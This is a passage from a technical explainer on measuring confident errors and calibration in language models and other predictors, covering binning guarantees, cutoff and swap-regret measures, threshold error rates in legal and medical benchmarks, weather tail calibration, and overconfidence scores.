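The result is distribution-free, meaning it assumes nothing about the model or the questions except that the marked answers and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. The guarantee no longer holds if the model is given harder questions after the test. The basic theorem also assumes that no two confidence values are equal. Stated percentages violate this assumption, but a randomized version of the method handles ties and adds an arbitrarily small amount to $\varepsilon$.

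For confident errors, the main weakness is that $\varepsilon$ is the same in every bin. In the example above, a reported confidence of 0.99 guarantees an accuracy of only about 0.89, which allows up to about 11 errors per 100 answers instead of one. By the same formula, a margin of 0.01 would require about 265,000 answers. Using fewer bins narrows the margin but makes the confidence values less informative, until a single bin gives every answer the same confidence. Gupta and Ramdas suggest five bins for 1,000 answers, ten for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000.

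### The worst case over ranges

Histogram binning replaces a model's confidence values with new ones and does not certify the originals. The worst-case calibration error over the individual original values can't be estimated when they vary continuously. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated predictor whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a finite sample, no two probabilities are equal, so the tester sees only one outcome at each value, and the accuracy there is 0 or 1. Every measured gap is therefore at least 1/3, however large the sample. Pooling answers into bins can give a stable estimate, but only of each bin's calibration error.

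Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose taking the worst case over ranges instead. They reason that most decisions depend on whether a probability is above or below some cutoff. A doctor rarely needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% one, but does need to know whether a patient is above the 80% that calls for immediate attention. Their Cutoff Calibration Error is

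$$\Delta_{\mathrm{Cutoff}} = \sup_{I} \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - C)\,\mathbf{1}\{C \in I\}\bigr]\Bigr|,$$

where $C$ is the confidence, $Y$ is the mark (1 or 0), $I$ is any range of confidence values, and $\mathbf{1}\{C \in I\}$ is 1 for answers inside the range and 0 for the rest. The symbol $\sup$ means the largest value over all ranges. To estimate it, the tester adds up mark minus confidence for the answers in a range, divides by the number of answers in the whole test, and repeats this for every possible range.

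Because of that division, the measure equals a range's share of all answers multiplied by the gap in that range. Model A's worst range contains only the 300 answers at 0.60 and gives 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030. Model B's contains only the 100 answers at 0.99 and gives 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030. The two models tie, as they did on the ECE. The weighting does protect the measure from small groups, since the four extra answers leave model A's score at 0.030.

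The Cutoff Calibration Error can be smaller than the ECE but not larger. If a model is underconfident by 0.10 on the less confident half of its answers and overconfident by 0.10 on the other half, its ECE is 0.10. Its Cutoff Calibration Error is 0.05, because the two errors offset each other in any confidence range that spans both halves.

### Testable and actionable measures

Rossellini and colleagues call a calibration measure testable if one can estimate it reliably from a finite sample. They call it actionable if a small value guarantees that people who act on the probabilities lose little by doing so.

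The ECE is actionable, but it is testable only when the confidence takes a limited number of values, as stated percentages often do. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change in the probabilities that would make them perfectly calibrated. It is testable but not actionable, because decisions based on the probabilities can be terrible even when the distance is tiny. Suppose a model answers three-quarters of questions correctly, and gives every right answer a confidence of 0.749 and every wrong answer 0.751. Changing every value to 0.75 would make the model perfectly calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.001. But anyone who accepts only answers with a confidence of 0.75 or above would accept every wrong answer and no right ones.

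The Cutoff Calibration Error is testable in the sense that its estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for any model and any set of questions. However, the guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. With probability $1 - \delta$, the estimate is within $(20 + \sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)})/\sqrt{n}$ of the truth, which is 0.70 for 1,000 answers and $\delta = 0.1$. The constant of 20 probably reflects the method of proof more than the real error. With 1,000 answers from a calibrated model, the result for one fixed range has a standard deviation of at most 0.016.

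The guarantee about decisions applies to a person who accepts an answer if its confidence is at least $\tau$ and withholds it otherwise. The loss is $\tau$ for accepting a wrong answer and $1 - \tau$ for withholding a right one. At $\tau = 0.99$, for example, the first loss is 99 times the second. With these losses, accepting is the better choice exactly when the probability of being right is at least $\tau$. Rossellini and colleagues compare this person's average loss with that of someone who first corrects the confidence values using the best monotone rule, meaning the best rule that keeps their order. The difference is at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error.

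For models A and B the limit is therefore 0.06 per answer, or 60 per 1,000. The actual costs per 1,000 answers are these:

| Model | Threshold $\tau$ | Cost when trusting the confidence | Cost under the best monotone rule | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 162.6 | 132.6 | 30 |
| A | 0.99 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 162.6 | 162.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 37.3 | 7.3 | 30 |

The largest extra loss is the same for both models but occurs at different thresholds. Someone who trusts model A at a threshold of 0.60 incurs 23% more loss than necessary, while someone who trusts model B at 0.99 incurs five times the necessary loss. People who use only a high threshold would learn more from the table row for that threshold than from the worst case.

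The comparison with monotone rules is also restrictive. Rossellini and colleagues defend it by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. But model B is less accurate at 0.99 (69%) than at 0.80 or 0.90, so the best rule for using its confidence is not monotone either. At $\tau = 0.80$, no monotone rule improves on trusting its confidence, but a rule that accepts only the answers at 0.80 and 0.90, withholding even those at 0.99, would save 11 per 1,000. Confident errors can produce savings of this kind, and a guarantee limited to monotone rules leaves them out.

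### Swap regret

Bairaktari and colleagues address this limitation using swap regret, which is how much a person could have gained, in hindsight, by consistently replacing each action with some other action. For example, someone who can accept an answer, check it quickly or send it to a specialist might find that everything they checked quickly should have gone to the specialist. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when people who take its probabilities at face value have no swap regret in any decision.

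An existing measure, the Calibration Decision Loss, is the largest swap regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is actionable but not testable, for the same reason as the ECE. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can be both if people respond to the exact probability. For the Cutoff Calibration Error, they cite a 2024 result by Roth and Shi that gives an upper bound on swap regret proportional to the number of available actions. The Cutoff Calibration Error is therefore useful for a choice between accepting and withholding, but less useful when there are more options.

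Their solution is to change how people use the probabilities. They assume that people round a probability to a grid of multiples of $1/m$ before choosing an action, so that many predictions share each value. Their measure, the Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), rounds each probability at random to one of the two nearest grid points, with the odds set so that its average stays the same. For each $m$ it then computes

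$$\mathrm{SCDL}_m = \max_{i}\left(\sum_{j \leq i} \pi_j \left(q_j - \tfrac{i+1}{m}\right)_{+} + \sum_{j > i} \pi_j \left(\tfrac{i}{m} - q_j\right)_{+}\right),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of predictions that land on grid point $j/m$, $q_j$ is the share of those that come true, and the subscript + turns negative numbers into zero. Roughly, the formula places a threshold near $i/m$ and adds up the cost of every group of predictions that falls on the wrong side of it. The final score is the smallest value, over $m = 2, 4, 8$ and so on, of the larger of $\mathrm{SCDL}_m$ and $1/m$. Finer grids reduce the rounding error but leave fewer predictions at each point, and this choice of $m$ balances the two.

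For any decision, people who use a grid matched to the score have a swap regret of at most four times the score. The score's estimation error shrinks nearly as fast as that of the Cutoff Calibration Error. In simulations where the best correction did not keep the order of the probabilities, the SCDL continued to track swap regret, but the Cutoff Calibration Error did not.

The SCDL also weights each group by its share of the predictions, $\pi_j$. At $m = 64$, model A scores 0.023 and model B scores 0.028. This small difference comes from the allowance for rounding, which reduces A's moderate gap more than B's large one.

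The same weighting means that a low score on any such measure doesn't guarantee good calibration at the top of the confidence scale. A model with a Cutoff Calibration Error or ECE of 0.030 could still be wrong on every answer in a confidence range that holds 3% of the answers or fewer.

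## Error rates above a confidence threshold

The most direct way to measure confident errors is to pick a confidence threshold, such as 0.90, and count the wrong answers at or above it. Researchers then divide this count by one of three totals, which gives rates with similar names but very different values.

### One count, three rates

Models A and B each gave 1,000 answers and got 271 wrong. Each model had 300 answers with a confidence of 0.90 or higher, 200 at 0.90 and 100 at 0.99. Model A got 21 of these 300 wrong, and model B got 51 wrong.

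| Rate | Confident errors divided by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among confident answers | all answers at or above the threshold | 21/300 = 7.0% | 51/300 = 17.0% |
| Confident errors as a share of all answers | every answer in the test | 21/1000 = 2.1% | 51/1000 = 5.1% |
| Confident share of errors | all wrong answers | 21/271 = 7.7% | 51/271 = 18.8% |

Simple identities connect the three. Let $E_\tau$ be the number of confident errors at threshold $\tau$, $N_\tau$ the number of answers at or above it, $E$ the number of wrong answers at any confidence, and $n$ the number of all answers. Then

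$$\frac{E_\tau}{n} = \frac{E_\tau}{N_\tau} \times \frac{N_\tau}{n} = \frac{E_\tau}{E} \times \frac{E}{n}.$$

The factor $N_\tau/n$ is the coverage, the share of questions answered when a program accepts only confident answers. The factor $E/n$ is the model's overall error rate. For model A, both products come to 0.021.

The error rate among confident answers matters to someone who has received a confident answer or who runs a program that accepts such answers unchecked. It does not measure coverage, the share of answers that reach the threshold. If a model gives only three answers at or above 0.90 and all three are right, its error rate is zero, but a program that accepts only answers above that threshold would accept almost none of the model's answers.

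The share of all answers that are confident errors gives the number to expect per 1,000 questions, which helps in estimating total harm. This share can't exceed the overall error rate, and it is low for any model that rarely reports high confidence. It could fall because the model has become more accurate or merely because it reports high confidence less often.

The confident share of errors is the proportion of mistakes that a reviewer would miss by checking only the answers below the threshold. It can rise when a model improves. If model A learned to correctly answer 100 of the questions it now gets wrong with 0.60 confidence, its errors would fall from 271 to 171, but its confident share of errors would rise from 7.7% to 12.3% even though its confident answers stayed the same.

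Testers also need to state whether answers exactly at the threshold count as confident. If they count only answers above 0.90, the 200 answers at exactly 0.90 are excluded, and the error rate among confident answers becomes 1% for model A and 31% for model B.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) confuses the two rates. It describes its overconfidence rate as the fraction of all responses that contain a strong expression of certainty and are wrong, but its formula gives the error rate among only the responses that contain such an expression. The results follow the formula, so the 15.22% reported for GPT-4o is the share of its strongly worded answers that were wrong. The choice of rate affects how languages compare. By the formula, GPT-4o's rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. It used strong expressions in 42% of its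 English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones, so as a fraction of all responses the rates would be about 5% and 14%.

### A legal audit

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) measure a High-Confidence Error Rate in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* They wrote 60 scenarios in Indian contract law from the facts of decided cases, removing names, dates and places so that the systems could not recognize a famous case. In early 2026 they gave the scenarios to the consumer versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) and Perplexity on the web, and Meta AI in WhatsApp. Each system had to give a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence from 1 to 10. Wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or above counted as high-confidence errors.

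| System | Wrong verdicts (of 60) | Wrong at 9 or above | High-Confidence Error Rate | Confident share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 57% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 64% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 100% |

The High-Confidence Error Rate is the share of all answers that are confident errors, because the formula divides by all 60 cases. The abstract describes it as the percentage of incorrect verdicts that came with such high confidence, which a reader could easily mistake for the figure in the last column.

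Meta AI's 31.7% equals its overall error rate, the maximum possible, because it gave all its wrong verdicts a confidence of at least 9. ChatGPT made half as many mistakes as Perplexity, but the two were highly confident in similar proportions of their mistakes.

John and colleagues do not report how many correct verdicts came with a confidence of 9 or more, so their data give only a lower bound on the error rate among confident answers. If all 53 of ChatGPT's correct verdicts were that confident, it gave 57 confident answers and got 4 wrong, a rate of 7.0%. The same reasoning gives at least 16.4% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. If a 9 means a probability of 0.9, a calibrated system would make about six errors in 60 such answers. Meta AI made 19, which is strong evidence of overconfidence. ChatGPT's four errors are not strong evidence of overconfidence unless most of its confident answers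 were at 10. John and colleagues treat the rate as a measure of risk, not as a formal estimate of calibration.

The errors cluster in the last ten scenarios, which concern a 2018 amendment that made it easier to obtain a court order enforcing a contract. ChatGPT got seven of these right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five, compared with ten, nine and eight on the first ten scenarios. On whether the amendment applies to earlier contracts, Meta AI reported a confidence of 10 and presented the matter as settled, although the Supreme Court had recalled its ruling on the point in 2024. John and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have contributed to the confidence, because it told each system to act as a senior judge and deliver a definitive verdict. In a test of 60 cases, one error changes the error rate by 1.7 percentage points.

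### A medical benchmark

A larger test shows that the rates can rank the same models in different orders. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models on all 1,273 questions of MedQA, a set of US medical examination questions with four options each. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each, instead of writing text as a chatbot does. Its confidence is the probability of the option it chooses.

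The researchers also tested 15 configurations of ordinary generative models, most of which were more accurate. The best reached 96.9%, compared with 89.1% for the best decision model. However, they asked the generative models only for the letter of the answer, so the confidence results cover only the decision models. The table shows five of the decision models at a threshold of 0.90. Its last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

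| Model | Accuracy | Answers at 0.90 or above | Wrong | Error rate among confident answers | Share of all answers | Confident share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 88.3% | 877 | 15 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 979 | 26 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Decider V1.1 27B | 87.8% | 963 | 29 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 18.7% |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 199 | 6 | 3.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
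| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 1,017 | 110 | 10.8% | 8.6% | 49.8% |

Kev 4B has the best figures in the last two columns, yet it was the least accurate of all 28 configurations. It made few confident errors because it gave only 16% of its answers a confidence of 0.90 or above. Solar Decide gave 80% of its answers that much confidence, including half of its mistakes. Someone who lets confident answers through unchecked would do best with JEV.

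Ranking the models by an average score would have put a different one first. Freyer and colleagues also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the mark, for which lower is better. Luna Decisions had the best Brier score of the 13 models, at 0.071, and JEV scored 0.074. But 2.7% of Luna Decisions' confident answers were wrong, compared with 1.7% of JEV's.

The two results are compatible because the Brier score covers every answer, and even a correct answer adds to it when the confidence is moderate. JEV gave 396 answers with confidence below 0.90, and Luna Decisions gave 292. The penalties Luna Decisions avoided by giving fewer of these answers outweighed those for its 11 additional confident errors. Both differences are small, and the confidence intervals for the two error rates overlap, so the data do not show which model is safer at 0.90.

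The questions have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Choosing from four options is also easier than clinical work, where the right answer may not be on any list.

### Observed and expected errors

An error rate of 3% can be good or bad calibration, depending on the confidence behind it. To judge it, a tester can take the ratio of errors made to errors implied, used earlier for single confidence values, and extend it to every answer at or above a threshold $\tau$. This observed-to-expected error ratio is

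$$R_\tau = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers with } c_i \geq \tau}{\sum_{i:\,c_i \geq \tau} (1 - c_i)},$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$. A ratio of 1 means that the model made as many errors as its confidence implied. A higher ratio means overconfidence above the threshold, and a lower one underconfidence. The invented models give these results:

| Threshold | Answers | Expected errors | A: errors | A: ratio | B: errors | B: ratio |
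|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 241 | 271 | 1.1 | 271 | 1.1 |
| 0.70 | 700 | 121 | 121 | 1.0 | 151 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 500 | 61 | 61 | 1.0 | 91 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 21 | 21 | 1.0 | 51 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 31 | 31 |

The models are indistinguishable over the whole confidence scale but differ by a factor of 31 at the top. Model B's ratio at 0.90 is only 2.4 because the calibrated answers at exactly 0.90 account for 20 of the 21 expected errors. At any threshold, the less confident of the included answers dominate the ratio, so a single value may not reveal a problem at higher confidence.

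Underconfidence at one level can even fully offset overconfidence at another. In the earlier example of cancellation inside a bin, the model made no errors at 0.91, where its confidence implied 4.5 errors, and five at 0.99, where it implied 0.5. The ratio is therefore 1 at a threshold of 0.90 but 10 at a threshold of 0.99, so testers should compute it at several thresholds.

The medical benchmark gives each model's average confidence on answers above 0.90, which is enough to calculate the ratio of actual errors to the number implied by that confidence. JEV's 877 confident answers had an average confidence of 0.982, which implies about 16 errors, and it made 15. Luna Decisions' average of 0.991 implies about 9 errors, but it made 26, about three times as many. Solar Decide made 110 errors, about five times the 21 its confidence implied.

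Decider V1.1 and Kev 4B were both wrong on 3.0% of their confident answers, but their ratios of actual to expected errors were about 2.5 and 0.5. Decider V1.1 was overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.988 on these answers, and Kev 4B was underconfident, with an average of 0.941. A program that accepts every answer above 0.90 runs the same risk of error per accepted answer with either model, but a doctor who reads the confidence itself would trust Decider V1.1 too much and Kev 4B too little.

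When the expected number of errors is small, rounding alone can distort the ratio. Luna Decisions returned a probability of exactly 1 for 707 of its answers, which implies that all 707 were correct. If each of those values had been 0.995 before rounding, the expected number of errors above 0.90 would rise from about 9 to about 12, and the ratio would fall from 3 to about 2. At a threshold of exactly 1, the expected number is zero and the ratio is undefined.

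### Reliability diagrams on a logarithmic axis

Errors near the top of the confidence scale are hard to see on an ordinary reliability diagram. Luna Decisions' answers with a confidence of 0.90 or above have an average confidence of 0.991 and an accuracy of 0.973. On a diagram 10 cm tall, that point lies less than 2 mm from the diagonal, although errors are three times as common as the average confidence implies.

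Plotting error rates instead of accuracies solves this problem if the scales are logarithmic, where every factor of ten takes up the same length. The horizontal axis shows the implied error rate (1 minus the average confidence), and the vertical axis shows the observed error rate. If both axes run from 0.001 to 1 over 10 cm, the same point lies about 16 mm above the diagonal.

For a single bin, the vertical distance from the diagonal is the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio:

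$$\log_{10}(\text{observed error rate}) - \log_{10}(\text{implied error rate}) = \log_{10} R.$$

Equal distances therefore mean equal ratios anywhere on the diagram. Model B's answers at 0.99 confidence have an implied error rate of 0.01 and an observed rate of 0.31, which puts them 1.5 orders of magnitude above the diagonal. Model A's answers at 0.60 confidence have an implied rate of 0.40 and an observed rate of 0.50, which puts them only 0.1 orders of magnitude above it. On an ordinary diagram, the two gaps are 0.30 and 0.10.

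A logarithmic axis needs different bins. A single bin from 0.9 to 1.0 would pool answers whose implied error rates range from one in ten to almost zero, so the natural bins run from 0.9 to 0.99, from 0.99 to 0.999 and so on. Each usually holds fewer answers than the last. A bin with no errors cannot be plotted, because zero has no logarithm, so the tester has to show an upper limit instead. Answers with a confidence of exactly 1 cannot be plotted either. The logarithmic diagram also compresses the lower end of the scale, where model A's gap would be easy to miss, so it works best alongside the ordinary one.

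### Choosing the threshold

When a program decides which answers to accept, the threshold should come from the costs. Suppose that having a person check an answer costs $k$ and that accepting a wrong one costs $L$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right costs $(1-p)L$ on average if the program accepts it. Accepting is cheaper than checking when

$$p > 1 - \frac{k}{L}.$$

If a check costs \$2 and an accepted error costs \$200, the threshold is 0.99. The formula uses the true probability of being right, which equals the confidence only if the model is calibrated. At 0.99 confidence, 31% of Model B's answers are wrong, so accepting them would cost an average of \$62 each. Users therefore have to measure the error rate of the answers that pass a threshold before using it.

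The error rate among all accepted answers is the wrong figure for this check, because it includes answers far above the threshold. In the medical benchmark, lowering JEV's threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 adds 118 answers, of which 14 (11.9%) are wrong, but the error rate among all accepted answers rises only from 1.7% to 2.9%. A hospital that aimed to keep the overall error rate below 3% could accept the added answers, even though at the prices above each would cost about \$24 to accept and \$2 to check.

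Raising the threshold does not always lower the error rate. Model B's error rate among confident answers is 18.2% at a threshold of 0.80, 17.0% at 0.90 and 31% at 0.99. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 removes answers that are more often correct than the ones that remain.

A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. At 0.90, the error rates of the 13 decision models ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%. One alternative is to compare models at equal coverage, for example on the most confident half of each model's answers. This comparison uses only the order of the confidence values, so rescaling them does not improve a model's position. Another is to compare coverage at a fixed error rate. With a limit of about 3%, JEV can answer 995 questions at a threshold of 0.80, while Kev 4B can answer 199 at 0.90.

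Confidence values may change from one run to the next. Across three runs, JEV's confidence in its answer stayed the same on only 45% of questions, though the average change between two runs was 0.014 to 0.015. Freyer and colleagues point out that an unchanged answer with a confidence of 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in another would go to a reviewer the first time and pass unchecked the second.

When testers are comparing models and have no figures for the consequences of errors, they have to balance a higher confidence threshold against the smaller number of answers above it. They should fix the thresholds before seeing the results, since choosing them afterwards can make a model look better or worse than it is. If they choose a threshold because it gave a low error rate, they need a new set of marked answers to estimate that rate fairly.

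### Tail calibration in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have a similar problem, because a forecast can be reliable on ordinary days and unreliable about storms. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions that forecasts of extreme events should meet. Each forecast gives a probability for every possible amount of a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall. The tester picks a high threshold $t$, for example 15 mm, and checks two things.

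The first requirement, occurrence, is that rainfall should exceed the threshold $t$ as often as the forecasts imply. The test divides the number of days above $t$ by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding $t$ over all days. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts understated the risk. The observed-to-expected error ratio is the same calculation with wrong answers instead of days above $t$, but it includes only the confident answers.

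The second is severity: when rainfall does exceed $t$, the amounts should be spread as the forecasts said. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability of at most $x$ mm, and $y$ the amount that fell. For each day above the threshold, the tester computes

$$z = \frac{F(y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)},$$

which is the part of the forecast's probability above $t$ that lies between $t$ and $y$. Suppose a forecast gave a 10% chance of more than 15 mm and a 2% chance of more than 30 mm, and 30 mm fell. Then $z = (0.98 - 0.90)/0.10 = 0.8$. If the forecasts are right, the values of $z$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A pile-up near 1 means that heavy rain was heavier than the forecasts allowed for.

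Each condition can hold without the other. A forecaster who doubles the probability of every amount above $t$ gets severity right but occurrence wrong. Allen and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gets occurrence right but severity wrong, because the predictions vary from day to day in the right proportions but have no connection with the actual weather. The total number of heavy-rain days matches the forecasts, but when heavy rain falls, the forecast is usually an ordinary one that understates the amount.

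Their formal definition requires both conditions to hold in the limit as $t$ approaches the largest possible value. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) states them at a fixed threshold, since every practical test has to use one.

Allen and colleagues prove that such forecasts can pass the usual check, which pools all days, without being calibrated in the tail. Tail calibration is guaranteed under a stricter condition, that outcomes on the days with any particular forecast have the distribution it predicts. Similarly, a language model can have a small ECE and still be miscalibrated at the top of its confidence scale.

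Allen and colleagues showed that forecasts with similar average scores can differ in tail calibration. They corrected a European weather centre's 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in two ways, once with a logistic distribution and once with a distribution designed for extreme values. The logistic version's average score was about 1% better, but it was badly miscalibrated for rainfall above 10 mm because it gave too little probability to very large amounts. The extreme-value version was much better calibrated, though statistical tests still showed a fault in severity at 5 mm and weak signs of one in occurrence at 15 mm.

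Training can improve calibration in the tail but worsen it elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues trained models of UK wind speed with an added penalty for tail miscalibration, which made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable and forecasts of common winds less reliable. Without such a penalty, more flexible models were still miscalibrated in the tail.

The severity of an error can't be measured when an answer is simply right or wrong. If the answer is a quantity, such as a drug dose, a tester could check how far off the wrong answers were as well as how often they occurred.

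### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts of extreme events only on the days when an extreme event happened can reward forecasters who exaggerate the risk. Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in a 2017 paper that Allen and colleagues cite. Suppose one forecaster predicts a storm every day and another gives a 20% chance on days when storms follow one time in five. If only the days with storms count, the first looks excellent and the second looks poor. A forecaster who expects to be judged this way has to choose between honest forecasts and a good reputation.

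Average confidence on wrong answers can make a perfectly calibrated model look worse than an overconfident one. Model A is overconfident at 0.60, and its average confidence on its 271 wrong answers is 0.675. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence values would make 241 errors, with an average confidence of 0.685. Its average is higher because it makes fewer errors at 0.60 to bring the average down.

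The confident share of errors has the same flaw, because it is computed only from wrong answers. A model that gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.99 and got ten wrong would be perfectly calibrated, yet its confident share of errors would be 100%. The measure can help estimate how many mistakes a review process will miss, but it should not be used to rank models by calibration. The error rate among confident answers and the observed-to-expected ratio don't have this flaw, because they select answers by confidence, which is assigned before the answers are marked.

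Both conditions for tail calibration avoid rewarding a forecaster for always predicting storms. The occurrence ratio counts the forecast probabilities for every day, including dry ones, so such a forecaster does badly. The severity check uses only extreme days, but it first conditions each forecast on exceeding the threshold, using only the part of its probability above that threshold.

### Tails of confidence, outcomes and topics

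The word "tail" has different meanings in work on calibration, depending on how the tester selects the cases:

| Tail of | Cases selected | Example | Known before the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | the answers with the highest confidence | JEV's 877 answers at 0.90 or above | yes |
| Outcomes | the most extreme events | days with more than 15 mm of rain | no |
| Topics | questions on rare subjects | diagnoses of ultra-rare diseases | yes |

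Errors on rare topics are confident errors only if the model is confident when it makes them. If a model gets most questions about ultra-rare diseases wrong at a confidence of 0.20, those errors do not count toward its error rate above a threshold of 0.90. A model can also be wrong at 0.99 confidence on common subjects. Jiang and colleagues found a high ECE on ultra-rare diseases, but it covers all of a model's answers about them, so it does not show how often the most confident answers were wrong.

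## Scores that charge more for more confident errors

With a threshold of 0.90, a wrong answer at 0.99 counts the same as one at 0.90, and a wrong answer at 0.89 does not count at all. Some researchers therefore use scores with no threshold that penalize overconfidence more as confidence rises. These scores differ mainly in how steeply the penalty increases. A steeper penalty separates models A and B more clearly, but it makes the result depend more on the few answers with the highest confidence.

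### The Overconfidence Error

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, introduced the Overconfidence Error (OE) because confident but wrong predictions can be especially harmful in high-risk applications. It uses the same bins as the ECE:

$$\mathrm{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Bigl[\mathrm{conf}(B_m) \times \max\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m),\, 0\bigr)\Bigr].$$

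The formula changes the ECE in two ways. The maximum sets the gap of an underconfident bin to zero, so only overconfidence counts. The extra factor, which is the bin's average confidence, makes the same gap count for more at higher confidence. Models A and B each have one overconfident bin:

$$\mathrm{OE}_A = 0.3 \times 0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.018, \qquad \mathrm{OE}_B = 0.1 \times 0.99 \times 0.30 = 0.030.$$

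Model B's OE is only 1.65 times model A's (0.99/0.60). The extra factor is confidence, which cannot exceed 1, so it hardly changes near the top of the scale. Moving a gap from 0.90 to 0.99 confidence raises its penalty by 10%, even though the implied error rate falls by a factor of ten. The OE also weights each gap by its share of answers, as the ECE does, so the earlier model with ten errors in 20 answers at 0.99 has an OE of just under 0.010, about half of model A's.

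One benefit of ignoring underconfidence is that the four lucky answers that raised model A's MCE from 0.10 to 0.50 leave its OE at 0.018. But a model can lower its OE by being less confident about everything. Thulasidasan and colleagues saw this in their experiments with mixup, a training method that blends random pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportions. As they made the blending stronger, OE kept falling, while ECE was lowest at moderate settings and then rose because the networks had become underconfident. With well-chosen settings, mixup reduced both measures on image datasets and on three text datasets, although the text models were sentence classifiers far simpler than today's language models.

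### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto and colleagues charge each wrong answer $1/(1-c)$, where $c$ is its confidence. Their Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) is

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1 - c_i}.$$

The penalty for an error is the number of answers a calibrated model would give, on average, for each error it makes at that confidence. This is 100 answers at a confidence of 0.99 and 2.5 at 0.60. Adding the penalties for all wrong answers therefore gives the number of answers a calibrated model would need to give to make the same errors at the same confidences. Dividing by $n$ compares this with the number of answers the model actually gave.

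| Confidence | Answers per expected error | A: errors | A: answers implied | B: errors | B: answers implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 150 | 375 | 120 | 300 |
| 0.70 | 3.33 | 60 | 200 | 60 | 200 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 40 | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 31 | 3,100 |
| All | | 271 | 1,075 | 271 | 4,000 |

A calibrated model has a CSR of 1, apart from chance variation. Model A's CSR is 1.075 and model B's is 4.0. Model B made the errors that a calibrated model would make on a test four times as long.

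The CSR is also the average of the observed-to-expected error ratios at each confidence, weighted by the share of answers there. For model B, that is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 4.0. A small group of answers gets little weight, but its ratio can be large enough to raise the CSR noticeably. The model with ten errors in 20 answers at 0.99 has a CSR of 0.98 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98, well above 1, although its ECE is only about 0.01.

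As with the observed-to-expected ratio, underconfidence in one group of answers can hide overconfidence in another. A model that makes no errors on half of its answers and twice the expected number on the other half has a CSR of 1.

A model can also keep its CSR low by giving every answer a confidence of 0, because each error then adds only $1/n$ and the CSR equals the error rate. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore also report the confidence-weighted accuracy, the sum of the confidences of the right answers divided by the sum of all confidences. It is higher when a model is surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Model A scores 0.759 and model B scores 0.743, so the measure adds little information about confident errors, and the researchers acknowledge that measures of this kind don't detect overconfidence.

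They also prove that, for any set of answers with at least one wrong answer, some assignment of confidences makes the CSR arbitrarily large while keeping the ECE below $1/n$. One such assignment gives one wrong answer a confidence of $1-\delta$, for some tiny $\delta$, and every other answer a calibrated confidence. That wrong answer adds less than $1/n$ to the ECE, because it has a weight of $1/n$ and its gap is below 1, but it adds $1/(n\delta)$ to the CSR. With 1,000 answers and a confidence of 0.999999, it adds less than 0.001 to the ECE and 1,000 to the CSR.

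A single answer can therefore determine the CSR, whether the model got that answer wrong or the grader marked it wrongly.

### The test for overconfidence

A calibrated model rarely scores exactly 1, so a tester needs to know how much the CSR varies by chance. In a calibrated model, an answer at confidence $c$ adds $1/(1-c)$ to the sum with probability $1-c$ and nothing otherwise, which gives it a variance of $c/(1-c)$. The standard deviation of the CSR is therefore approximately

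$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{1-c_i}}.$$

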